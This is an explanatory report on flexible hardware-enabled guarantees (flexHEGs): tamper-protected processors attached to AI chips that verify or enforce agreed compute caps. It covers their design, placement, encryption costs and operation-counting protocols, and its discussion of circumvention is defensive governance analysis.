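# Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips: secure enclosures and updatable rules

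## What is being proposed, and why?

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed security system for the chips that train and run advanced AI models. Each chip or group of chips would sit in a tamper-protected enclosure with a small processor whose design anyone may inspect. The processor would observe what the chips compute, sign statements about it and, if the parties want, block computations that break agreed rules. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties could change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

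The proposal addresses an old problem in arms control. Two rival states may each be willing to limit their AI development, for example by capping the size of training runs, but only if the other does the same. Each then needs to check that the other is complying, but letting foreign inspectors into data centres and training records would reveal the secrets over which the two are competing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) adds that such openness could even speed up the race by helping technology spread between the competitors. A neutral inspector who saw everything and reported only whether a state had complied would avoid these problems. Within one country, a cloud provider can sometimes do that job, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out, but there may be no body to which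 rival great powers would all grant that much access. Rival firms face a milder version of the problem, since they may want to prove that they follow a safety rule without showing how they build their models.

FlexHEGs would use a device to do an inspector's job. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching it to the chips because frontier AI development needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make.

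### The machines and the cryptography

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU or Google's TPU, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Accelerators sit inside servers, flat trays that also hold ordinary processors and network cards. Servers slide into racks, and cables connect many racks into a cluster so that thousands of accelerators can work on one job. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, four to a tray, and Meta used 16,000 accelerators to train the largest of its Llama 3 models. Seen alone, an accelerator seems to do little but multiply matrices, so an observer has to follow the traffic among many of them to learn what they are producing together.

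This report uses four terms from computer security. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components, beneath any software the user installs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Attestation combines all three. A device uses a key locked in its hardware to sign a statement about its identity, its firmware or what it has computed. An attestation can be trusted only if that key stays secret, and the physical enclosure is meant to protect it.

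### One sealed device

A flexHEG has two parts. The guarantee processor observes the accelerator, signs claims about its use and can block it. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier with sensors that protects both chips from tampering. Petrie and Aarne keep the two parts separate, partly to simplify the engineering and partly because different parties may need to design and make them. In the version they favour for strong guarantees, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path, an arrangement they call an interlock.

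In normal use, the owner might train a model on a few thousand sealed accelerators under an agreement that caps the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications, in any one training run. The devices identify themselves to each other and set up encrypted links. During training, each guarantee processor counts its accelerator's operations and attaches a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result it passes on. At the end, the receipts show how many operations each device contributed to the finished model. The guarantee processors add these up and sign a statement that the total is below the cap. The owner can give this statement to a foreign government without revealing the model's design, its training data or even the exact count.

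In one proposed design, a technician who drilled into the enclosure to reach the signing key would cut a fine conductive mesh embedded in the wall. A sensor would detect the change in electrical resistance, and a circuit would erase the secret keys, leaving the device unable to sign anything. In a stricter configuration, the same signal would also blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the accelerator, making it permanently unusable. Petrie and colleagues want this circuit to be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

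Some months later the governments agree on a lower cap. They issue new firmware containing the changed ruleset, and a required number of them sign it. The operator loads the file, the guarantee processor checks the signatures, and the new cap applies. An operator cannot keep the old cap for long by refusing the update, because the guarantee processor would block the accelerator if no update arrived within a set period, three months in the paper's example. The operator can carry the update in by hand, so none of this needs an internet connection.

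### Proving and blocking

The cap in this example could work through verification or enforcement. Under verification, the owner proves something about the chip's past or present use. A verification-only flexHEG blocks nothing, so an owner who tires of the agreement can stop reporting, and the other side then draws its conclusions and retaliates. Under enforcement, the guarantee processor stops any run that would break the ruleset, whoever holds the chip and whatever they intend, so the guarantee also covers future use.

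Verification works only on parties who care about retaliation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a state that lets some of its chips "go missing", moves them to a secret data centre and denies everything. A terrorist group with smuggled chips would not report to anyone. A rule enforced by the chip itself would still hold in both cases.

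Aarne and Petrie lean towards the view that verification would make for a more stable treaty than enforcement. They argue that a state is tempted to defect by the head start it would gain. Under verification that head start is short, because the other side can drop its own restraint the same day it detects the breach. Under enforcement, a state that has secretly found a way round the locks can advance while its rivals are still restricted by theirs. The argument would not hold if a few hours of rule-breaking could win a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

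They support the general claim of stability with a simple model of a two-sided race. By their figures, both sides would stay in an agreement if victory is worth about 1.5 times the present balance of power, the first to defect has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A rough check gives nearly the same result. If the present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, the first defector expects 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 from a race without catastrophes, which is more than the 1 from staying in. A catastrophe risk of about 11 per cent lowers the expected value of defecting to 1. But the result depends on the 1.5. If a government valued victory at three times the status quo, the necessary risk would be about 56 per cent, and many governments might not believe the risk is that high.

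### Two kinds of cheat, two kinds of seal

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the adversary is covert, meaning it cheats only if it expects not to be detected, or overt, meaning it is willing to break the rules openly.

Verification has to deal only with covert adversaries, since a state willing to commit an open breach can stop reporting instead of tampering. Tampering helps a covert adversary only if its false attestations pass as honest ones. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to prevent this, because any opening or alteration leaves traces for a later inspector to find. The adversary might hide tampering with a handful of devices by reporting them lost, but could hardly do so for a large share of a data centre. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could put hundreds of specialists on a covert effort, and note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in rigging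 the company's emissions tests.

When the guarantees are used for enforcement, the risk of being caught breaking a seal may deter nobody, because a government that has decided to leave a treaty does not care what inspectors find. If it can cut out the guarantee processor and keep the accelerator running, the rule binds it only for as long as it chooses to comply. The enclosure therefore has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects an intrusion as it happens and disables the accelerator before the attacker reaches the guarantee logic. Such an enclosure is much harder to build, and it also faces a stronger attacker. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts looking for a flaw that works on a country's whole stock of chips.

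Tamper evidence is enough only if someone can inspect the device and the parties can tolerate misuse until then, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) noted in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A thief who wants a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may need to break into only one device once, and a seal that reveals the break-in a month later is no help. An attacker who steals a signing key could also forge attestations until the next inspection. Erasing keys as soon as a device detects tampering is useful against these threats, even if nobody wants to destroy accelerators.

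### From the original vision to the 2025 version

The concept comes from David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad". The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) set two requirements. There should be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should have as much flexibility as possible without new hardware. The memo described compelling prototypes as possible by the end of 2025. It also presented on-chip checking as a way to avoid chip registries, location tracking or even human inspections.

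James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple published the interim report on 23 August 2024. It turned the idea into a list of components and called the guarantee processor a "secure processor". The same four wrote the overview of a three-part report dated April 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the parts on engineering and international security. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, commissioned all three parts. Ammann and Dalrymple had listed ARIA as their affiliation in the interim report, so the fullest case for flexHEGs comes from the people who conceived them and from their funder.

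In Dalrymple's original vision, the device would apply an internationally agreed ruleset entirely by itself, have no software bugs, and be secure against physical attack. It would not need to "phone home" (send information back to an authority), and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Davidad says that owners must be sure the device will never covertly spy on or interfere with their data, whatever firmware it later receives, and that governments must be sure owners cannot evade the limits on what it will run. He wants rules that can change perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could be used in an emergency, and updates that can permanently restrict what later updates may do.

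By April 2025, Dalrymple and three co-authors had concluded that key parts of this were probably out of reach, at least for early versions. They broadened the term flexHEG to include devices whose users send at least minimal information to others, by choice or because a government requires it. They also treated the enforced ruleset as one of several possible configurations, with verification alone as a major alternative.

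Their first reason is that a chip cannot detect malicious intent from a computation alone. A chip that searches a computer system for weaknesses performs the same operations whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced models are also not defined precisely enough for an automatic check to withstand attempts to fool it. If the chip cannot settle such questions alone, some information has to go to an authority.

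A device that nobody ever inspects must have nearly flawless rule-checking, updates and tamper protection, and Petrie and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could justify that much confidence in the technology before it has seen wide use. Early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The permanent limits on future updates would require a formal language in which to define "backdoor" or "phoning home", and a bottom layer of firmware that must be right the first time because nobody can ever correct it. Even if engineers managed this, the parties with power over the rules might refuse to limit that power, and states might see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty.

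Petrie and Aarne describe this as a broader definition. It is also a retreat, because it brings back the registers and inspections that the memo hoped to avoid. The security standard is weaker too, requiring only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors. Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best way to preserve the original aim, a chip that never forces its user to report, is probably to drop compulsory rule updates and configure the chip for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners impose on themselves for a fixed time. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, also puts verification first, with examples such as a developer proving that a model passed certain safety tests.

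### What the design has to achieve, and at what cost

Petrie and Aarne break the design down into 25 requirements under six goals.

| Goal | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Guarantees about past and future workloads | General-purpose logic, access to workload data, an accurate clock, control over the accelerator, automated checks |
| Security against circumvention and theft | Protection against remote and physical attacks, encrypted and authenticated communication, confidential storage |
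| Authorised updates | A secure process that accepts a change only with the required approvals |
| No backdoors | No hidden surveillance, control or deliberate flaws, and a way for outsiders to verify this |
| Little burden on developers | Low cost and power use, compatibility with existing cooling, racks and networks, few false alarms, little disruption to maintenance and daily work |
| Timely deployment | Readiness for large-scale use by 2027, on different types of accelerator and at short notice |

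They do not expect every system to meet the whole list and consider partial versions useful in narrower settings. For instance, a device used only for verification does not need to control the accelerator.

Nine of the 25 requirements concern the burden on developers. How much extra cost would be tolerable depends on who wants the system. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that 1 to 2 per cent would be tolerable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulation requires it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. For a $10 billion data centre, those shares come to $100 million to $200 million, $500 million, and $2 billion. The lowest allowance is tight, because they estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between Nvidia's H100 accelerators would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. Encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network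 would take about 0.5 per cent.

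## Where does the guarantee processor sit, and what can it see and block?

What the guarantee processor can observe and block depends on which of the accelerator's connections it sits on. The busiest connection runs to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the accelerator that hold the model's weights and intermediate results. On an H100 it carries about 3 terabytes per second (TB/s). NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between neighbouring accelerators, carries 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s). PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's components, carries 128 GB/s and leads to the wider network through a network interface controller (NIC).

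### Six places to put it

Petrie and Aarne consider six positions. Two are inside the accelerator's package, either on the die (the piece of silicon that carries the main circuits) or on a chiplet (a smaller die mounted next to it). A third is inside the HBM. The others are the NIC, the server management module (a small computer through which technicians monitor and restart a server remotely) and a card in a spare PCIe slot. Petrie and Aarne say more about what the processor could observe from each position than about what it could block, so the third column below is inferred mainly from how the hardware is wired.

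| Position | What it can observe | What it can stop | How reliable its readings are | Can owners retrofit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Potentially the whole state of the chip | Any computation | Very, though outsiders may struggle to audit the chip | Only as new firmware for existing cores |
| Chiplet | Data routed through it | The flow of that data | Good, if the enclosure protects the short links | No |
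| HBM | Weights and intermediate results | Access to memory | Good, since it reads the contents directly | No, it needs a new kind of memory |
| NIC | Traffic to the wider network, and memory on request | Traffic to the wider network | Good for traffic, weaker for memory | Yes |
| Management module | Power use, and perhaps memory | Starting or powering the server | Weak, because it is off the main data path | Yes, easily |
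| Plug-in card | Memory on request | Nothing by itself | Weak, for the same reason | Yes, if a slot is free |

A guarantee processor could monitor the most activity if it were on the same die as the AI chip. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processor cores for management and security, and some form a unit with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. An attacker would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits, to alter signals that never leave the die. Chips would also be harder to divert from the supply chain before they receive a guarantee processor, because the factory would make both in one step.

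A purpose-built block on the die would arrive late, however. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding one to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. They add another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, for the new generation to displace the old one in frontier work. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the change would have finished between about early 2029 and early 2033, later than their own target of 2027. New firmware for the cores already on the chip would be much quicker, but only the manufacturer can sign it, and a foreign auditor would find it hard to verify what a proprietary chip does with it.

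HBM is an attractive place for the guarantee processor because every leading accelerator depends on it and it varies less between brands than most other parts. A processor there could copy the memory at random moments and recompute a sample of the results. Current HBM has little or no programmable logic, though Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add some when Petrie and Aarne wrote.

The management module and the plug-in card are the easiest to install and also the easiest for an attacker to deceive. Both could read the accelerator's memory by direct memory access (DMA), which lets one component fetch data from another without involving the main processor. But the data would pass through several other components on the way, and a sophisticated owner might substitute false data at any of them.

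Nvidia's own security features also limit what retrofitted monitoring devices can see. Its GPUs have a confidential computing mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that this mode lets the management controller read only anonymous information about the card's health. It also turns off the performance counters that record how the chip is working, because a spy could infer the workload from them. Petrie and Aarne note that the mode also blocks DMA by other companies' devices. Unless Nvidia made an exception for them, an owner could therefore prevent most retrofitted devices from monitoring the chip by turning on a legitimate privacy feature.

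### The interlock

An interlock is the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so data cannot bypass the guarantee processor. Incoming data waits in a buffer that the guarantee processor can read, and the interlock then passes it on or withholds it. Outgoing results take the same route, and the interlock encrypts them before they leave the enclosure.

The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box when it is the chip's only connection. The chip can then work only on inputs the interlock admits, and nobody can use a result the interlock does not release. The guarantee processor can log the inputs and results and recompute a sample of the results, without relying on the chip's own reports or knowing how its circuits work. Engineers could then adapt the design to an unfamiliar accelerator with less help from its maker. Some rules still require information about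 what happens inside the chip. To count operations, for example, the interlock needs an estimate of the work done on the chip, which might come from performance counters, the code sent to the chip or its power use.

The drawback of an interlock is that it slows down the chip if it can't keep up, whereas a passive sensor can stay in service for years as accelerators get faster. An interlock also has to handle more data the closer it sits to the die. On an H100, one between the die and its memory would have to handle more than twenty times as much data as one on the PCIe connection, and any added delay there would hurt performance. Petrie and Aarne would give the guarantee processor direct access to a simple buffer and control of the encryption circuits, and leave the rest of the data path to the hardware that already runs it. In an easier version, the processor would only read the buffer and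 would not encrypt anything.

For a retrofit, they prefer the network interface card (NIC), which is already a separate part that data centre operators can replace with one from another maker. A modern NIC has programmable processors and encryption circuits, and handles up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second.

But a NIC works as an interlock only for traffic that leaves the group of accelerators joined by NVLink. Nvidia lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth for each of its current Rubin GPUs, so about 87 per cent of the GPU's external link capacity bypasses the NIC. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack could work together on a model without sending any data to each other through a NIC.

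Whether this matters depends on the rule. The rack can perform 1.26 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, it would take more than six years to reach 10^26 operations, a cap that Petrie and Aarne use as an example, but 23 days to reach 10^24. A processor in the NIC could therefore enforce a high cap on training runs by monitoring the network, but to enforce a low cap it would need to monitor the computation inside the rack.

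It could find out by reading the GPUs' memory through DMA, but those readings could be false. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to fake a whole workload when the network traffic is genuine but the memory readings are false. A larger group of directly linked chips, such as Google's TPUs in their grid networks, would leave a larger blind spot.

### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon already uses network cards as a security boundary across its cloud business. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, handles all of a server's outside connections on separate cards with their own processors. Customers' programs run on the main board and can reach the network or storage only through those cards. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the encryption keys for storage and networking exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, where neither customers' programs nor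 Amazon's staff can reach them. Recent cards encrypt traffic between servers without slowing it down and accept signed firmware updates without interrupting customers' work.

AWS's *Passive communications design* describes how the cards listen for commands, carry them out and return results, but never contact another service on their own. FlexHEG's designers likewise say that a device should not "phone home".

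Nitro also shows that a network card needs additional hardware to control a whole server. Amazon puts a second chip on the main board, wired to the reset pins of the main processors. When the server starts, this chip holds the processors in reset until the main Nitro card has checked the server's firmware. It also intercepts later attempts to rewrite that firmware. A flexHEG in the NIC would need a similar connection to stop an accelerator from computing, since the card alone can only cut the accelerator off from the network.

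Amazon has put unusual effort into showing that the system works as described. It used formal methods to prove mathematically that no network message can cause a memory error in the part of the main card that interprets commands. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group that upheld all of Amazon's security claims. It also describes a new component that isolates customers from one another, backed by 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. So a company can build a small, heavily verified gatekeeper and run it at large scale without a noticeable loss of speed.

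This arrangement depends on trusting Amazon, which designs the cards, writes and signs their firmware, and owns the buildings where they run. The customer Amazon guards against is usually remote and cannot touch the hardware, whereas the owner of a flexHEG may have the device on a laboratory bench. Other cloud companies have their own cards and procedures for managing their networks, and Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing them would be possible but costly.

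### Forming an encrypted cluster

An interlock can follow a model through a data centre only if it can identify which devices are exchanging data. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, it does this from the way the devices set up their encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only that device can decrypt it, using its private key. This method is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange session keys, which both encrypt and decrypt and are fast enough for bulk traffic.

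1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, showing which devices may send data to which. Every device has a unique identity number.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a central authority or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on its output path.
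5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved receiver and sends it to them.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session key with its private key. It may also check that the sender has approval to communicate with it.
7. The receiver loads the session key into the decryption circuit on its input path, and data can start to flow.

The third step determines how much an outside body learns and controls. In the central version, each guarantee processor requests permission from a governance system to send data to the devices on its list. The system returns the devices' public keys and a signed approval, which may limit time or bandwidth. Operators must therefore report a cluster's layout before starting a job, which Petrie and Aarne think could be a useful level of openness between states. The outside body could also block the job by withholding approval.

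In the decentralised version, the devices themselves look up one another's keys in a table, which the manufacturer would normally supply. Whoever controls the table decides which devices count as genuine, so rival states are unlikely to want one company to control it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them.

Some network switches add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through. These switches would have to become flexHEG devices themselves, because they need to decrypt the results to add them.

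The protocol gives each sender one session key, which all its receivers share. This suits AI training, where one accelerator often sends the same data to many others. With a separate key for each pair, a sender with 100 receivers would have to encrypt the same data 100 times, and a cluster of 1,000 devices that all communicate with one another would need 499,500 keys instead of 1,000.

The weakness is that an attacker who extracts the keys from any one of the 100 receivers can read everything the sender transmits to the group and send false data in the sender's name to the other 99. Petrie and Aarne propose that the sender occasionally sign a hash of its recent traffic with its private key, which no receiver holds. Receivers would then detect a forgery at the next signature. The signatures don't prevent eavesdropping, so an attacker hoping to steal a model's weights could still gain a great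 deal from one compromised device.

### What encryption costs

For bulk traffic, Petrie and Aarne choose AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts the data and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect any change. Most of the work doesn't depend on the message, so a circuit can prepare a stream of random-looking bits in advance and combine it with the data on arrival. Encryption therefore adds almost no delay, and the circuit can send the tag separately after the data.

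Their estimate of the computing cost starts from a single byte. The AES part takes 14 rounds of about 4 operations, which they round to 50, and the tag adds roughly half as much again, making 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers. Encrypting all NVLink traffic at 900 GB/s would take 900 × 10^9 × 75 = 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second, or 3.4 per cent of the chip's capacity. The same sum gives 11 per cent for HBM and 0.5 per cent for PCIe. (The last line of their printed calculation uses the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but the 0.5 per cent is correct for 128 GB/s.)

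Nvidia's current specifications for the Rubin GPU list no rate for 8-bit integers, so the nearest equivalent is its rate for 8-bit floating-point numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Connection | H100 bandwidth | Share of H100 | Rubin bandwidth | Share of Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% | 19.2 TB/s | 8.2% |
| NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 3.4% | 3 TB/s | 1.3% |
| Wider network | 0.128 TB/s | 0.5% | 0.45 TB/s | 0.2% |

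On these figures, encryption takes a shrinking share of the chip's capacity, because arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth. The trend reverses if the measure is integer operations. Wccftech, a hardware news site, gives Rubin's integer rate as only 0.25 × 10^15 operations per second, an eighth of the H100's. At that rate, NVLink encryption alone would use 90 per cent of the chip's capacity. Nobody would build it that way, since dedicated circuits can do the job. The percentages roughly compare the work of encryption with the chip's main task, but they don't measure the hardware it would need. An estimate of that would start from the area and power of an encryption circuit that can keep up with the link.

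Measurements of Nvidia's confidential computing mode are better evidence, although they include other sources of slowdown. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that turning the mode on reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent when an HGX B300 system ran a large language model, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. The average loss was about 5 per cent for short prompts and 3 per cent for long ones. Nvidia attributes most of the loss to the extra work of sending jobs securely to the GPU and slower transfers between the main processor and the GPU. Both averages exceed the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would accept in typical cases, and the largest losses exceed the 5 per cent they allow for when regulation requires the system. The tests did not cover training.

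If the interlock cannot encrypt everything, it could check a sample. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which two devices share a secret random number that determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication tag. The other blocks carry fake tags that an outsider cannot distinguish from genuine ones, and the receiver checks only some of the genuine tags. This saves most of the work, but the data is no longer secret and small changes usually escape detection. If the receiver checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters 300 blocks has about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding every check, but one who alters a single block has a 99 per cent chance. The devices would therefore always have to authenticate the most important blocks, such as those reporting how much computation a job has used.

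### What Nvidia already sells

Confidential computing is the closest thing to a flexHEG on the market. The GPU and the main processor create a protected environment whose contents the server's operator cannot read or change. Before a customer sends any secrets, the GPU produces an attestation with a key that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory, and a verification service compares the attestation with known good values.

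In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early version that covered a single server, and its limited reach was a serious obstacle. Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted on systems with eight Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation), citing performance. By August 2025, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, up to eight of the newer Blackwell GPUs could share one protected environment with encrypted links between them.

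Nvidia says that the protection in its Vera Rubin rack, now in full production, covers the whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. Encryption at NVLink speed, for which Petrie and Aarne could only give an estimate, is now a product feature. A frontier training run fills many racks, so a guarantee about the whole run also needs protected links between racks.

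Software in such an environment could already do part of a guarantee processor's work. It could log what a customer loads and runs, and sign a certificate that the job followed a rule. Petrie and Aarne think this might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat it. They also see it as a good place to develop automatic checks before dedicated hardware exists.

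It falls short of a flexHEG in three ways. First, an owner can run other software with no checks in it, so the system can prove compliance but cannot enforce a rule. Second, a rival government may not accept that Nvidia both designs the chip and signs the firmware. Third, Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats the system is not meant to stop.

### What the processor itself needs

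A dedicated guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing an accelerator maker's secrets. To start safely, the processor needs secure boot, which rejects firmware without a valid signature, and rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. Attackers commonly get around secure boot with a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply while the chip checks the signature, which causes a vulnerable chip to accept false firmware. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results.

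It also needs a secure source of random numbers, because anyone who can guess a session key can read the traffic. Rules that expire require a reliable clock, because counting hours of use would let an owner leave chips idle and save up running time for later. The encryption circuits should not reveal keys through their timing or power use, and the signatures should ideally withstand attacks by quantum computers. Petrie and Aarne also ask for enough memory to store months of logs and a way to detect changes to them.

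Petrie and Aarne suggest looking at existing open-source designs such as OpenTitan as a foundation, and they also cite Caliptra, which is also open source. Both are roots of trust, small protected blocks that hold a device's keys and verify its firmware before anything else runs. They would therefore be a natural basis for secure boot and for signing claims. The company zeroRISC has worked on quantum-resistant secure boot for OpenTitan.

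An interlock needs much more than a root of trust normally provides. For a version based on the NIC, Petrie and Aarne want encryption at 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, a buffer on the data path and the ability to read the accelerator's memory. Ideally, they also want the processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 compute units, though they accept that a slower one might be enough. Even 1/192 of the older H100's capacity is about 10^13 operations per second, tens of thousands of times the speed of a small security controller that executes a few hundred million instructions per second. OpenTitan or Caliptra could hold the keys and check the signatures, but other circuits would have to handle the traffic and recompute the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the complete block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

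## How would the processor check a rule?

Suppose the parties agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. A regulator could ask each developer to declare its chips and what they did, but Petrie and Aarne point out that this might miss a deliberate lie. A developer with its own data centre could claim that it uses 80 per cent of its computing power to serve users and 20 per cent to train models, when it is using all of it for one training run. It could also present the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs. Petrie and Aarne propose to address this with the receipt that each guarantee processor attaches to its results.

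### Counting on one chip

Nvidia's engineers have tested a way to estimate the count for one accelerator from its performance counters (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026). They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are busy by the clock speed as a share of its maximum, which gives the fraction of the chip's peak speed in use. In controlled tests, after they corrected for padding in the calculations, the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the expected figure. For a chip running at 40 per cent of its peak, an error of 2 points changes the count by 5 per cent.

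Across 608 real training jobs, the hardware counters' measurements had a correlation of only 0.78 with the training software's figures, but some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 per cent of peak speed when the counters showed 26 per cent, because its formula overstated the work. A developer's own figure can therefore be wrong by a factor of two without any intent to deceive. The counters' measure does not distinguish between number formats, but an H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the interlock would need information about the format. It would also need an exception from Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which turns performance counters off.

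The rule must specify which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a run that a developer declares as 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Unless a treaty specifies whether repeated operations count, one honest party's total could be 50% higher than another's, and they could disagree about when a run reaches the cap.

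### Counting across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne's method for many accelerators has four steps.

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. The interlock generates a new session identifier and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, its interlock attaches its whole log, which has one entry for each source that has contributed so far.
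4. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log. If both logs list the same source, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have influenced the data. When a finished model leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate with the full log, so a later run can build on the model without losing or repeating its history.

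A single running total, though simpler, would count the same work more than once. Suppose device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000, which A adds to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. Another exchange with no new work would give 8,000 on B and then 13,000 on A. With separate entries, B returns "A: 2,000; B: 1,000". A already has its own entry of 2,000, so it adds only B's entry and gets the correct sum of 3,000. Keeping the higher count for each session works because a session's count can only rise, so the higher count is always the more recent one.

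The method tends to overcount, since it includes everything a chip did earlier in the session, even a failed experiment. Petrie and Aarne mention a case where it might undercount. If a developer uses many chips to generate artificial training examples and discards the bad ones, a chip whose examples were all discarded sends nothing and never appears in the log.

Accelerators may also start sending a result before they have finished computing it, which would make the attached count too low. The interlock would therefore add an allowance for the remaining work and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeded that allowance. The allowances don't build up from one transfer to the next, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding the counts.

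Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 for the count. A million sources therefore take 28 megabytes (MB), which Petrie and Aarne round up to 30. They consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Sending 30 MB over a 100 GB/s link takes 0.3 milliseconds. That adds 3 per cent to the transfer time of a 1 GB message but quadruples that of a 10 MB message. An accelerator that sent 1,000 messages a second would use 30 per cent of its link's capacity for logs.

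Merging the logs could take longer than sending them. If a small controller executes 300 million instructions per second and needs ten for each entry, it takes about 33 milliseconds to merge a million entries. A very large cluster would need dedicated circuits, less frequent logs or shorter ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for a group of accelerators. This should work if each accelerator belongs to only one group, since overlapping groups would reintroduce the double counting.

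### Data from outside

Every training run takes in data from outside the sealed devices. An operator could bring in the results of an earlier run as if they were ordinary training data, and the log would not include the computation that produced them.

One remedy is to have an auditor inspect the data and confirm that humans produced it, perhaps by reading random samples and verifying where they came from. The interlock hashes incoming data and adds the hash and the amount of data to a log. Someone can later check that the hash matches one from the auditor. Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, but the log would keep a total so that they could not add up unnoticed.

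Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing gateway devices at the edge of the data centre instead, to hash the contents of all traffic entering or leaving the cluster. The operator would keep the original data, and an auditor could pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a share p of the records is false, the probability that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks and one false record in a thousand, this is 96 per cent, however much data the centre handles. With one false record in a million, it is only 0.3 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at finding a large smuggled model, which fills many records, than a short message. The design also relies on physical monitoring of the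 building, because a hidden cable would bypass the gateway.

The other remedy is to require a delay. An auditor or a public blockchain could show that the hash of the incoming data existed a certain time ago, without anyone vouching for the contents. Petrie and Aarne consider a cap of 10^26 operations with a three-month delay, and say that a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 by continuing from one run to the next would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the minimum wait is 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves.

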